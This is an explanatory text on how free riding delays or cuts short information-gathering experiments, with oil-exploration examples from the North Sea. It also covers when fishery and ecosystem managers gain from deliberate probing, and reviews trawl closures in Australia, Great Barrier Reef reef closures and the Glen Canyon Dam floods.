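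Suppose two firms own one tract each and can see each other's results. The first to drill expects to lose 0.5. The firm that watches expects to gain 1.75, because it drills only after a strike. So neither drills, although drilling would be worth 1.25 to them jointly. Each firm would like the information but prefers that the other pay for it, which economists call *free riding*.

Free riding also delays wells that are worth drilling for their own sake. If the chance of oil is 0.35, the first driller gains 0.5 and the watcher gains 2.45. Suppose the firms are in identical positions, neither expects the other to go first, and interest is 5 percent a year. Waiting a year costs a firm 0.025 in interest on the 0.5, but the firm gains an extra 1.95 if the other drills during that year. The cost and the expected gain balance when each firm has about a 1.3 percent chance of drilling each year, so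 the first well comes after 39 years on average. There is no delay if both firms expect the same one to go first.

| | Chance of oil 0.25 | Chance of oil 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| First driller | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Watcher, if the other drills | 1.75 | 2.45 |
| One owner of both tracts | 1.25 | 2.95 |
| Two owners who see each other's results | 0 in total | 1 in total, after a long delay |
| Two owners who keep results secret | 0 in total | 1 in total, at once |

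Secrecy ends the delay in the right-hand column, since neither firm has anything to wait for, but the firms are no better off. Each now drills without knowing the other's result, and 65 percent of the time they pay for two dry wells instead of one.

### Why groups stop too early

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the two-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by acting, from one player to many. Each player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option whose unknown quality is the same for everyone. Any player's trial informs all of them, so information is a public good and each player is tempted to leave the trials to others.

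Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified the model by assuming that a bad risky option never succeeds, so a single success proves that the option is good. Their examples include health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. As long as nobody succeeds, everyone grows more pessimistic about the option.

The payoffs and timing in the experiment in *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) can be used to calculate when a player should stop trying the risky option. The safe option pays 10 a second. A good risky option pays 2,500 about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average. The game ends at a random moment, after 120 seconds on average. Let *p* be the probability that the risky option is good. Trying it for one more second costs 10 − 25*p* in lost income and brings a success with probability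 *p*/100. A success is worth an extra 15 a second for 120 seconds, or 1,800, so the information gained in that second is worth 18*p* to the player who tries.

A lone player therefore stops when 18*p* = 10 − 25*p*, at a probability of 0.233. A success is worth 1,800 to each member of a group, so a pair acting together should continue until 36*p* = 10 − 25*p*, at 0.164, and a group of three should continue to 0.127. (Hoelzemann and Klein's table of limits has 0.103 and 0.054 instead, which result from squaring the group size in their formula. The payoffs they calculate for efficient groups match the correct limits.)

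Groups whose members act separately stop experimenting sooner. Keller and colleagues study equilibria in which each player's choice depends only on the shared belief, and no player can gain by changing plans. If players switch options a finite number of times, someone must be the last to experiment, and that player has no reason to continue past the point where a lone player would stop. The group then tries the risky option no more in total than one person would. It also learns more slowly than it could, because near the end players take turns experimenting while the others collect the safe payoff.

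The loss from free riding may still be modest. With these numbers, a lone player expects 1,621, each member of an efficient pair expects 1,715, and each member of a pair that takes turns expects between 1,688 and 1,691. Players who take turns therefore gain more from watching each other than they lose to free riding. In the two-tract example, free riding eliminates this gain entirely because nobody can buy a small part of a well.

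The prediction also depends on how sophisticated the players are. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner and colleagues, 2019) lets players respond to one another's past conduct as well as to the shared belief, and shows that fully efficient equilibria then exist when payoffs include continuous random noise. In the game with conclusive successes, according to Hoelzemann and Klein, players in the best equilibrium of this kind no longer take turns, but they still stop experimenting where a lone player would.

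### When one experiment encourages another

Bolton and Harris also identified an opposing effect. A player may experiment more because others will respond with their own experiments, producing information sooner. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, give two conditions for this *encouragement effect*. A pioneer's trial must make others more likely to experiment later, and their later trials must be useful to the pioneer.

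The second condition fails on the two tracts, because the first driller learns everything from a strike. Suppose instead that each firm has room for one test well, which costs 1 and produces no income. The field is rich with probability one quarter. A test well always finds traces of oil in a rich field, and finds them one time in three in a poor field. Each firm can then build a platform for 6 that returns 13 on a rich field and nothing on a poor one.

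After one well with traces, the field is as likely to be rich as poor, and a platform is worth only 0.5. A firm with no neighbour would not drill that first well, since it would pay 1 for a half chance of finding traces and gaining 0.5. With a neighbour, the same traces make it worthwhile for the other firm to drill too. If the second well also shows traces, which happens two times in three, the chance of a rich field rises to three quarters and a platform is worth 3.75. Traces in the first well are therefore worth 2.5 on average, and the first firm drills because it expects the neighbour to follow, which gives it an expected gain of half of 2.5, minus 1, or 0.25. Keller and Rady prove that this effect appears in every equilibrium of their model, where a bad option sometimes succeeds, so a success is never conclusive. Free riding still makes all those equilibria inefficient.

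Players may also differ in the safe payoff they give up to experiment. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) show that in a two-player model, if these payoffs differ enough, there is an equilibrium in which the player with the higher safe payoff experiments less. They suggest this as a reason why startups often innovate before established market leaders.

### Free riding in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein had 100 participants play the game in Sydney in 2017, in groups of two or three. Participants saw their partners' choices and payoffs and could switch options at any time. In some groups the risky option had the same quality for every member. In the control groups the computer drew its quality separately for each member, so participants could not learn about their own risky option from their partners' results.

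The sharpest test is at beliefs between 0.233, the lone player's limit, and about 0.34 for pairs or 0.36 for groups of three. In this range, a lone player should always choose the risky option, but under any turn-taking equilibrium at least one player in each group should be free riding.

| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, control | Threes, shared quality | Threes, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
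| Time on the risky option, in that range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one player trying it | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

When the risky option had the same quality for everyone in a group, participants tried it less and still earned more, as expected if they learned from their partners. For pairs, the difference in earnings was just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. One member also tried the risky option alone much more often, which fits turn-taking better than the best equilibrium, in which everyone tries and stops together.

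Some of the holding back was not strategic. Participants whose risky options shared the same quality also tried the risky option less when they were optimistic enough that it was the better choice whatever their partners did. The additional shortfall in the free-riding range was statistically clear for pairs but not for groups of three. Control participants did not follow the lone player's rule closely either. In the free-riding range, where they should always have chosen the risky option, they chose the safe one about a fifth of the time. Once beliefs fell below 0.233, they should have stopped, but in games that lasted that long they still chose the risky option 66 to 76 percent of the time. Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, but their game does not test for one, because a success proved that the risky option was good, and Keller and colleagues' theory predicts no encouragement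 effect in that case.

### Oil wells in the North Sea

*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies every exploration well in the main British oil region of the North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government licensed blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres to companies, which could keep their well data confidential for about five years before it became public. About one well in five found oil, and the chances of success on neighbouring blocks had a correlation of 0.47, so a company could learn a good deal from a rival's well next door.

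Companies drilled more after nearby successes and less after nearby failures, and they responded 20 to 50 percent as strongly to a rival's wells as to their own. They were also more likely to explore a block when they held more of the blocks around it. This could be because companies collect licences where they expect oil. But Hodgson also found that companies explored less after the government licensed more nearby blocks to others, which points to deliberate waiting.

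He then estimated a model in which each company weighs drilling now against waiting to learn from others. By comparing how companies responded to their own wells and to rivals' wells, he concluded that they behaved as if they saw 64 percent of rivals' results before publication. The table shows simulations of the industry up to 1990, with surplus in billions of 2015 dollars.

| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus | Surplus, discounted to 1964 |
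|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated behaviour | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Companies expect to learn nothing by waiting | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| All results shared, drilling rules unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 | 7.0 |
| All results shared, companies adjust | 1,557 | 37 | 39.8 | 4.7 |
| Companies share results and maximize joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 | 13.0 |

Removing the motive to wait raises undiscounted surplus by 52 percent and brings exploration forward by about a year and a half. Sharing every result while companies keep their old drilling rules raises surplus by about 23 percent, because they waste fewer wells on barren ground. Neither simulation is a feasible policy, since no government could make companies believe that their rivals will never drill or stop them from responding to better information. The model also underpredicts how many blocks the companies developed, so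 the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Hodgson cites work by Hendricks and Porter (1996) on the Gulf of Mexico, where the probability of exploration rises sharply as a company's licence nears expiry, as one would expect if owners wait for each other until they no longer can. In American shale, geologists often know where the oil is but not which mix of water, sand and pressure will release it best. Hodgson reports that Steck (2018) found significant free riding while companies were uncertain about the best technology. Covert (2015) found that companies did not actively experiment with their fracking methods when the best inputs were uncertain, which is consistent with free riding but also with companies undervaluing experiments.

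### Getting someone to go first

Shared ownership is the most complete remedy in the two-tract example, because a single owner counts the value of a strike on both tracts. In Hodgson's simulations, joint profit maximization more than doubles discounted surplus. But the model takes the oil price as given, so it leaves out the higher prices that a merged industry might charge in other markets.

The firms could also stay separate and agree that the watcher pays the first driller 1.125, so that each expects 0.625. *Essays on the Role of Information*, a Caltech thesis that models exploration as a two-person game, describes arrangements for sharing information as quite common in the oil industry. Yet Hodgson finds that British companies shared much less data than would have been jointly profitable. He suggests that companies held back well data because it helped them in later licence applications,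 and that buyers and sellers could not agree on the value of data that only the seller had seen.

A government can change who sees the results by setting how long they stay confidential. Hodgson simulated several confidentiality periods and found that immediate publication raised discounted surplus by 28 percent compared with the five-year rule. A period of 7.5 years also did better than five, because companies gained less by waiting. These figures need caution because, in the table above, sharing all results and letting companies adjust lowers discounted surplus by about 12 percent, though that drop is within the simulation's margin of error. Immediate publication should amount to much the same thing, and the paper does not explain why the two results differ.

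Theory offers some support for keeping results private. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, analyse two players who can see each other's choices but not the results. If one player keeps trying, it may be because of a success, so the other stays optimistic for longer. The pair experiments at least as much as it would with public results. When players do not randomize, the pair's total number of trials is at most two below the number that would be best for both, and at most twice that number.

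To prevent waiting, a subsidy for the first driller must do more than cover its expected loss, because the other firm may still gain more by watching. With a one-quarter chance of oil, a payment of 0.6 turns the first driller's loss into a gain of 0.1, but the watcher still gains 1.75. If the firms again wait for each other at 5 percent interest, the first well comes after 165 years on average. A payment of 2 cuts the wait to less than two years, and only 2.25 removes it. If the government can name the firm that must go first, 0.5 is enough. Licence conditions can require a firm to drill, but the British ones were light. On almost a quarter of the blocks they explored, companies started only after the deadline for their required work had passed.

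Giving each company adjoining blocks would let it keep more of what it learns. Hodgson estimates that this raises discounted surplus by 4 percent, but that figure is doubtful because its column in his table is identical to the column for a different simulation, in which companies expect constant oil prices.

### When there is too much experimenting

Rivals may also drill too much. Suppose a well costs 3 and one pool worth 10 lies under both tracts with probability 0.7. One well can extract the whole pool, so a single owner drills once and expects a profit of 4. Two owners who drill at the same time split the pool. Each gains by drilling whether or not the other does, so both drill and expect 0.5 each, even though the second well adds no oil or useful information.

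*Do Firms Interact Strategically?* (Lin, 2019) points to both forces in the Gulf of Mexico, where a neighbour's well can provide information and also take oil. British rules removed most of the reason to race by making companies whose blocks share a reservoir divide the profit. *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) shows that firms with private information tend to drill too much where they think a large pool is likely and too little where they think it is unlikely. Bargaining over the information can correct too little drilling but not too much, because firms have a reason to hide what they know.

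Remedies for free riding can make things worse when other people bear the harm of a test. Suppose each well on the original two tracts, with a one-quarter chance of oil, also does expected damage of 2 to people who fish nearby. An owner of both tracts who ignores the damage drills 1.25 wells on average, gaining 1.25 and causing damage of 2.5. Two separate owners would not drill, which happens to protect the people who fish, and a merger or subsidy would remove that protection. An owner who had to pay for the damage would start only if it came to less than 1 per well. Firms that do not bear the harm of a new technology have the same reason to test it too freely.

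Sharing the harm does not solve the problem either. In the earlier threshold example, a resource collapses if total use exceeds an unknown level, and a single planner who starts from a safe level of 0.2 moves to 0.5. If two users each choose how much to use to maximize their own income, each uses 1/3, for a total of 0.67. The chance of collapse rises from 37.5 to 58 percent, and their combined average income falls from 0.31 to 0.28.

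## When is it worth managing a fishery as an experiment?

A single agency that sets the catch for a whole fishery has no rival whose results it can wait for. It decides the catch again each year, and each season shows how the stock responds to fishing. In the 1970s, fisheries scientists began to ask whether such an agency should sometimes make a *probe*, a departure from the action that looks best now, made in order to learn. They took their methods from control engineering, which studies how to steer a system while finding out how it behaves.

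### Spawners, recruits and two curves

In a salmon fishery, for example, adults return to their home river, the fleet catches some of them, and the rest spawn. The offspring that survive to return as adults are called *recruits*. The manager controls the number of spawners and wants to know how many recruits they will produce.

Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, used two standard answers. The first is the Ricker curve:

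*R* = *S* exp(*α* − *βS* + *v*)

Here *S* is the number of spawners and *R* the number of recruits. *α* measures how productive the stock is when spawners are few, *β* measures the effect of crowding, and *v* is the random effect of that year's environment. On the first curve, beyond a certain point, extra spawners crowd the river so much that the number of recruits falls. On the second, the Beverton–Holt curve, *R* is *S*/(*a* + *bS*) apart from the random effect, so recruits level off but never fall. A manager who knew the right curve would let the same number of fish spawn every year and catch the rest.

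Walters and Hilborn fitted both curves to records of sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia from 1939 to 1973, leaving out the very large run that comes every fourth year. The curves fitted about equally well. Managers were letting about one million fish spawn. The table gives the recruits, in millions, that each curve predicts, calculated from the printed values.

| Spawners | Recruits, Ricker | Recruits, Beverton–Holt |
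|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

At one million spawners, the curves differ by less than 3 percent. The environment moves the number of recruits up or down by about 30 percent a year, according to an exercise on these curves in Walters (1986), *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*. A manager who kept to one million spawners would therefore need more than 500 years of records before the gap between the curves reached two standard errors, compared with about five years at three million.

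Steady harvesting generally causes the same problem. Taking logarithms turns the Ricker curve into a straight line, ln(*R*/*S*) = *α* − *βS*, and the manager needs its slope. Lines with many different slopes fit a single tight cluster of points, so the manager can estimate the slope from the records only if the number of spawners has varied. With 20 years of data and a 30 percent random effect, the standard error of *β* is about 0.67 if spawners varied by only 0.1 million around their average, which is larger than the Fraser estimate of *β*, 0.44. If spawners varied by 0.5 million, the standard error falls to 0.13.

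Simulations in *Adaptive Probing Strategies for Age-Structured Fish Stocks* show that managers can hold a stock far below its best size without realizing that they are overfishing it. Once the catch and the fishing effort have varied enough, they get close to the best stock size even with very simple models.

Many fisheries have records with some useful variation, because fleets grew without control until they had obviously overfished. But Walters and Hilborn note that old records lose their value as the environment and the fish change. Walters also doubts that research can replace experience with a whole river. For example, biologists worried that crowded spawning grounds would spread disease, which a study of a few fish in a small area would not detect. His argument is convincing for effects that appear only at full scale, but it has little bearing on questions that a laboratory can settle.

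### Three managers, one fishery

Suppose the usual harvest policy yields 10 a year whether model A or model B describes the stock. A lighter harvest would yield 12 a year if B is true and 6 if A is true. The probability of B is 0.4.

A *non-adaptive* manager chooses a policy based on the starting belief and never revises it. The lighter harvest is worth (0.4 × 12) + (0.6 × 6) = 8.4 on average, so this manager keeps the usual harvest.

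A passive adaptive manager starts with the same policy and updates the belief every year. But both models predict 10 from the usual harvest, so the belief stays at 0.4 and the manager never changes the policy, even if B is true.

An active adaptive manager also considers what the lighter harvest would teach. A one-year probe with the lighter harvest gives up 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 on average. If it reveals the truth, the manager then has a 0.4 probability of gaining 2 a year from the better policy, or 0.8 a year on average. If each year counts for a fraction *δ* of the year before, these later gains are worth 0.8 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the probe is worthwhile if *δ* is more than two thirds.

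At 5 percent interest, *δ* is about 0.95 and the probe adds 14.4 to a fishery worth 210 under the usual policy, a gain of 7 percent. A manager who cares only about the next three years gains nothing, because two years of extra catch just repay the cost. *The Price of Knowledge* reaches the same conclusion with a simple fishery model, finding that long-term management favours taking risks to learn, while short-term management may leave a fishery with permanently poor yields.

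Whether the passive manager fails depends on the starting belief. If the probability of B were 0.7, the lighter harvest would be worth 10.2 and would look like the best policy. The passive manager would adopt it and learn the truth without intending to. Active and passive managers choose differently only when the policy that looks best is also uninformative.

Bond (2008), in *On the Potential Use of Adaptive Control Methods*, derives a general version of this condition. A manager should depart from the passive policy only if changing the action would change what the manager later believes and that belief matters for later decisions. For example, if the only unknown is a fixed number of fish that join the stock each year, the manager learns it equally well from any catch and has no reason to experiment.

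### Treating the belief as part of the stock

One year of light harvesting rarely shows for certain which model is right. Suppose instead that it points to the right model three times in four. A year that points to B raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.67, and a year that points against B lowers it to 0.18. The manager now has to decide each year whether to continue light harvesting.

The method for solving such problems is *dynamic programming*. Write *V*(*p*) for the value of the fishery when the probability of B is *p*, and *p*′ for next year's probability. Then

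*V*(*p*) = the larger of 10 + *δV*(*p*) and 6 + 6*p* + *δ*E[*V*(*p*′)].

The manager can choose the usual harvest, which leaves the belief unchanged, or the lighter harvest, which earns 6 + 6*p* on average and changes the belief. The manager can start from a distant final year, when only that year's catch matters, and work back one year at a time.

At 5 percent interest, the best plan is to harvest lightly until unfavourable years outnumber favourable ones, then return to the usual harvest for good. This adds 7.3, about half the gain from a conclusive probe. If A is true, the manager stops harvesting lightly after two years on average. If B is true, light harvesting is the better policy, but there is a one in three chance that early bad luck makes the manager abandon it for good. Even under the best plan, the manager sometimes settles on the wrong policy, because continuing the experiment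 would be expected to lose more than it gains.

In a real fishery the size of the stock changes too. The full equation is

*V*(*x*, *p*) = the largest value, over all possible actions, of this year's return + *δ*E[*V*(*x*′, *p*′)],

where *x* is the stock. Williams and Johnson (2017), in *Frequencies of decision making and monitoring in adaptive resource management*, show that the passive manager solves the same equation with the old belief *p* in place of *p*′. The passive manager expects the stock to change but plans as though no one will learn anything, and then updates after the results come in. Under an older definition, the passive manager acts on the single most likely model instead of averaging over all of them, so two studies of "passive" management may describe different policies.

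Keeping track of the manager's beliefs makes the calculation grow very fast. For the Ricker curve, Walters and Hilborn needed six quantities: the stock, the estimates of *α* and *β*, and three numbers for the uncertainty about them. With ten values for each quantity, ten possible catches and ten possible outcomes, they counted about 100 million calculations per time step. A curve with three unknown parameters would need ten quantities and about a trillion calculations. They therefore solved two simpler problems in which the manager already knows one of the two parameters, and each solution still took about five hours on their computer. Computers are far faster now, but each added unknown still multiplies the work.

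### How much does probing gain?

For the sockeye, Walters and Hilborn replaced the full calculation with a comparison of four plans. To decide how long each trial should last, one of them played the manager while the other secretly picked a curve and simulated catches from it until the manager felt sure which curve it was. They then simulated long-run catches, assuming that after the trial the manager would know the true curve and follow the best policy for that curve. The totals below are in millions of fish, with later catches discounted by 4 percent per four-year generation.

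| Spawners allowed | Length of trial | Total if Ricker is right | Total if Beverton–Holt is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | No trial | 77.2 | 92.4 |
| 1.5 million | 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 |
| 2.0 million | 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 |
| 3.0 million | 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 |

If the manager gives the Ricker curve a probability of 0.7, the plan with 1.5 million spawners is worth 86.9 on average, compared with 81.8 for the existing policy. The plan with 2.0 million spawners becomes better when the Ricker curve is less likely. Walters and Hilborn put the switch at a probability of 0.4, but the figures in their table give about 0.53.

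Most of this gain doesn't come from learning. On the printed Ricker curve, the average catch is highest at about 1.6 million spawners, so a manager who trusted that best-fitting curve would already have let more fish spawn. If the Beverton–Holt curve is right, that change alone raises the average catch by about 16 percent. Learning that it is right and raising the number of spawners to its best level, about 2.2 million, adds only another 4 percent.

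The trials also look too short. With a 30 percent random effect, a five-year trial at 2.0 million spawners would favor the wrong curve more than a third of the time, and a three-year trial at 3.0 million would do so almost a quarter of the time. Walters and Hilborn warned that an overconfident manager might choose a trial that reduces the catch and yields no information, and their warning seems to apply to their own example.

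Later comparisons mostly find small gains too. *Optimum Escapements in the Face of Alternative Recruitment Hypotheses* (Walters 1981) used dynamic programming to show that the best policy can involve active probing. But a simpler policy, which averages over the models and ignores the value of information, generally performs nearly as well. Walters still concluded that every fishery plan should include regular probing. Williams and Johnson note that active and passive policies may differ little in practice, and that the passive policy is much easier to compute.

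Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, studied a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Farming benefits from the pollution, but above a critical concentration the lake starts to recycle phosphorus from within and becomes murkier. The manager does not know whether the critical concentration is 0.2 or 0.7, and revises their beliefs about it each year.

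They found that probing is best over a wide range of beliefs and concentrations, but its expected value is small. In one pair of simulations, active management did better than passive management over the first twenty years by 0.4 percent when the critical level was low and by 2.6 percent when it was high. In 1,000 further simulations for each case, active management did better 89 percent of the time when the critical level was high but only 45 percent when it was low. Probing in this model often means adding phosphorus, which does more harm if the lake is already recycling it.

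The passive manager does well here because ordinary management keeps the lake where the two hypotheses make different predictions. Whenever the concentration lies between 0.2 and 0.7, their predictions for next year's concentration differ by 0.2, while random variation has a standard deviation of only 0.14. A manager who knew the critical level would aim for a concentration within that range, about 0.68 if the critical level were low and 0.51 if it were high. In the harvest example, the usual policy keeps the stock where the hypotheses make similar predictions, and probing is worth 7 percent. The lake also recovers, since recycling stops once the concentration falls back below the critical level.

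### A rational route to collapse

Small average gains are less reassuring when ordinary management can lead to a collapse. Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), in *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*, found that a manager who learns passively, choosing the pollution level that looks best each year and updating beliefs from the results, can drive a lake to collapse. According to Bond and Loomis, the manager in that model weighs two hypotheses, that the lake never recycles phosphorus and that it always does.

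Evidence can mislead a manager who considers only two hypotheses, that a lake never recycles or that it always does. Suppose the lake actually starts recycling only above some level of pollution, and a clear year is twice as likely if the lake never recycles as if it always does. After five clear years, a manager who began with even odds will have correctly updated between the two hypotheses to 32 to 1 in favour of a lake that never recycles. The manager will then see little reason to restrain pollution, even though neither hypothesis is true.

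Adding the threshold hypothesis to the list helps less than one might expect, because a lake below its threshold behaves exactly like a lake that never recycles. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, then after five clear years the never-recycling and threshold hypotheses each have a probability of about 49 percent. The evidence has nearly ruled out the always-recycling lake, but it does not show whether more pollution is safe. A manager who relaxes because the most pessimistic hypothesis has become unlikely may still push the lake across the threshold.

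Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) show in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* that managing an ecosystem to reduce its short-term variability can also push it into a degraded state. In the model in *Managing the resilience of lakes*, a society learns about its lake as it pollutes it. Active learning lowers the chance of catastrophic phosphorus levels, but the active learners do not achieve very clean water.

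### When a probe can destroy the stock

In the harvest example, a manager who finds that the lighter harvest was a mistake returns to the usual one and loses only a year's catch. Suppose instead that the untried policy is a heavier harvest. It again yields 12 a year if B is true, but if A is true it yields 6 in the first year and nothing afterward, because the stock collapses.

The table shows how probable B must be before one year of the untried policy is worthwhile.

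| Value of next year relative to this year | Stock recovers | Stock collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 78% |
| 2/3 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 9% | 83% |

Patience has opposite effects in the two columns. When the stock recovers, a manager who cares about the future has more years in which to use the answer and should probe even at slim odds. When the stock collapses, that manager has more to lose than one who cares only about this year, and should demand more confidence before probing. The answer is useless after a collapse, as with the unknown thresholds discussed earlier, so the only reason to choose the heavier harvest is the chance that B is true.

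The value of a probe therefore depends heavily on whether it raises or lowers the catch. For the Fraser sockeye, the informative step was to let more fish spawn, which gives up some catch but does not endanger the stock, so the first column applies. For a new fishery, the informative step is to fish hard, because only a small spawning stock reveals how fast the fish can multiply. Walters and Hilborn found that such high-harvest tests are worthwhile only if the manager already estimates productivity to be high. In older fisheries, where the unknown is how many fish the river can hold, they recommended low-harvest tests only at intermediate levels of uncertainty.

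The objection to risky probes is weaker if the manager has many similar fisheries. Suppose the lighter-harvest example applies to 20 lakes and the same model is true of all of them. A probe in one lake still loses 1.6, but the gain afterwards is 16 a year instead of 0.8. The probe is worthwhile even if next year counts for only a tenth as much as this year.

The same reasoning can justify sacrificing a lake. *Ecological Futures* (Carpenter, 2002) models a fish population that collapses when adults become scarce, because the adults eat the smaller fish that prey on their young. Preventing collapse takes more adults where the young have fewer places to hide, such as fallen trees along the shore.

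A later draft chapter by Carpenter, *Forecasting and Decision for Multiple Ecosystems Subject to Regime Shifts*, simulates experiments with this model. In one, a manager sets fish numbers and shelter at widely different levels in 25 lakes and watches for two years, letting some populations collapse. Afterward, the statistical model that includes shelter has a 99 percent probability, and the estimated thresholds are within about 10 fish per hectare of the true ones. In a cautious version with six lakes and less variation, the two candidate models remain about equally likely. The average threshold estimate is negative, so an analyst would conclude that the fish cannot collapse. Carpenter argues that a manager who avoids extreme experiments will then overfish most of the other lakes.

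This argument assumes that all the lakes work alike, that biologists count the fish without error and that the threshold stays constant. Even then, the large experiment is imprecise. Where shelter was poor, its estimate of the threshold was about 40 fish per hectare, but the true value was nearly 50. A manager who fished down to the estimate would have destroyed the stock, so Carpenter recommends using such experiments to set rough limits and then staying well away from them.

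## What happened when fisheries and ecosystems were run as experiments?

Models in which probing is worthwhile assume that a manager can change the catch and then see the effect. In practice, a manager also needs money for surveys, consent from people who may lose income, and some way to separate the effect of the change from other causes. Managers in Australia and the United States have tried experimenting on a continental shelf, a coral reef, a river and a population of wild ducks.

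### Trawl closures on Australia's North West Shelf

Taiwanese trawlers began fishing the North West Shelf, off tropical Western Australia, in 1972. In research surveys from the early 1960s, valuable emperors and snappers made up 40 to 60 percent of the fish by weight. By 1983 they made up about 10 percent, while cheaper threadfin bream and lizardfish had risen from about 10 percent to 25 percent.

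Sainsbury (1991), in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, considered several explanations that fitted the records. Fishing might have reduced the valuable species directly, other species might have displaced them, or the nets might have torn up the sponges and corals they lived among. Australian boats had started catching emperors and snappers in traps in 1984, and managers had to decide whether to favour traps or trawls. Three of Sainsbury's four models favoured traps and the fourth favoured trawls, so telling the first three apart would not have helped the managers decide.

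He estimated the present value of the fishery under several plans, in millions of Australian dollars.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continue the existing trawl fishery | 10.0 |
| Switch to traps at once | 35.4 |
| Trawl as before for five years, survey the fish, then choose | 35.6 |
| Stop all fishing for two years, try traps for three, then choose | 37.4 |
| Do the same on half the shelf and keep trawling the other half | 40.6 |
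| Learn the right model at once, then choose | 45.8 |

Surveys without a change in fishing were worth very little, because they gave managers little chance of recognizing the fourth model if it was true and no chance of finding out whether the trap fishery could grow. The trial on half the shelf was worth 5.2 million more than switching to traps at once, half of what knowing for certain which model was true would have been worth. As with the Fraser River sockeye, most of the gain did not come from learning, since switching to traps at once provided about 25 million of the 31 million gained over the existing fishery.

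Sainsbury concluded that an experiment should last 5 to 15 years, because a shorter one would too often identify the wrong model and a longer one would cost more than the extra knowledge was worth.

The state government saw merit in the proposal, but the federal government at first considered the existing fishery acceptable. They agreed to close one part of the shelf to foreign trawlers in October 1985 and another in October 1987, partly for other reasons. This left three areas with different fishing rules, which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, surveyed every year. Fish increased in the closed areas, and in 1988 Australian trawlers began catching them. Sainsbury had not anticipated this, and managers had to restrict the new fleet to keep some ground untrawled.

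Keesing, Althaus and colleagues (2021) report that the first analysis of the experiment found improvements in both the seabed and the fish stocks but could not determine the longer-term effects. In 2017 they surveyed 100 sites to see how the trawled marine communities had recovered after 25 years. The Fisheries Research and Development Corporation, which paid part of the cost, concluded that the region had largely recovered and that the experiment had achieved its aims.

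Keesing and colleagues had predicted that valuable fish would increase where trawling had stopped or fallen sharply, but the detailed results were mixed. The Fisheries Research and Development Corporation's assessment of the project reports that large seabed organisms increased in most closed areas, but that fish did not increase significantly in some of them. Fish did increase in some areas where trawling remained relatively heavy. The assessment's explanation is that the closed areas without a significant increase in fish never had much sponge habitat, while the more heavily trawled areas could support more. This is plausible, but researchers arrived at it after the prediction had failed. West of the present trawl fishery, sponges made up more than a tenth of the visible seabed life at 12 of 20 sites in the older surveys and at none of 13 sites in 2017. Keesing and colleagues could not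 explain that change.

The learning came from the closures, which created a contrast that surveys of a uniformly trawled shelf could not have provided. But each set of rules applied to only one area, so differences between areas could reflect local conditions as well as fishing. Sainsbury also co-wrote the 2021 report, so it is not an independent check on his experiment.

The experiment affected policy mainly through its design, because the closures were themselves a new policy. Sainsbury says that adaptive management was never formally the policy on the shelf, but that his analysis strongly influenced the rules, including the later separation of trap and trawl fishing. The 2017 survey cost about A$5.9 million, including in-kind contributions, and the Fisheries Research and Development Corporation thought the survey was unlikely to lead directly to any change in management.

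### Line fishing on the Great Barrier Reef

The line-fishing experiment on the Great Barrier Reef had the replication that the North West Shelf experiment lacked. From 1995, researchers followed 24 reefs in four groups of six. Some reefs stayed closed to fishing throughout. Managers allowed a year of heavier fishing on others and then closed them, so that researchers could track how the fish declined and recovered. Mapstone, Davies and colleagues wanted to learn how much fishing the stocks and reef communities could sustain. They also studied the target species and monitored others.

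Coral trout, the main target, were generally more numerous on closed reefs than on open ones, though the difference varied between regions. In 2004 the marine park authority closed about a third of the park to fishing under a separate programme to protect examples of every habitat.

*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters 1997) reports that environmental groups had bitterly opposed the experiment. They wanted more reefs closed and argued that computer models could show the effects of fishing. Walters answers this kind of argument by pointing out that several models usually fit the historical record equally well but make very different predictions about a new policy. That is a good reason to experiment on some reefs, but it does not determine how many are worth exposing to heavier fishing.

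### Floods below Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, traps the Colorado River's sand and holds back its seasonal floods, and the canyon's sandbars have eroded as a result. In spring 1996, the dam's operators released about 1,270 cubic metres of water per second for a week to see whether a flood would rebuild the sandbars. Walters estimated that restoring seasonal peak flows on rivers such as the Colorado would cost several million dollars a year in lost electricity for each dam.

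The flood quickly gave managers information about sand that later changed policy. It built up the bars within days, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, and the new deposits soon began to erode. Managers therefore timed the next experimental floods, in 2004 and 2008, to follow periods when tributaries had delivered new sand. In 2012 the government adopted a standing procedure for releasing floods when there was enough sand.

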